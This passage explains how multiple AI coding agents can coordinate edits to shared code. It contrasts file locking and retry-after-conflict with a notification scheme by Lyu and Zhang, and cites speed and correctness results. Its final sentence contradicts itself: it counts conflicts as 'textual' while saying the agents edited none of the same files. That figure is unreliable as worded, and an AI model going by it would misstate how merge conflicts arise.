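Delays and repeated work matter more when each turn takes minutes. According to Lyu and Zhang, locking a file makes other agents wait while one of them thinks, and the usual alternative, starting again after a conflict, wastes the work already done. Random retries would waste work in the same way. Their software notifies an agent when another has changed something it relied on, and the agent decides what to repair. On ten test jobs, this was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and correctness stayed within 5 per cent. A fixed rule that gives each agent its own files would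 not prevent every conflict. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling* replayed 715 pairs of overlapping changes to shared code, and in 47 per cent of the textual conflicts the two agents had not edited any of the same files.
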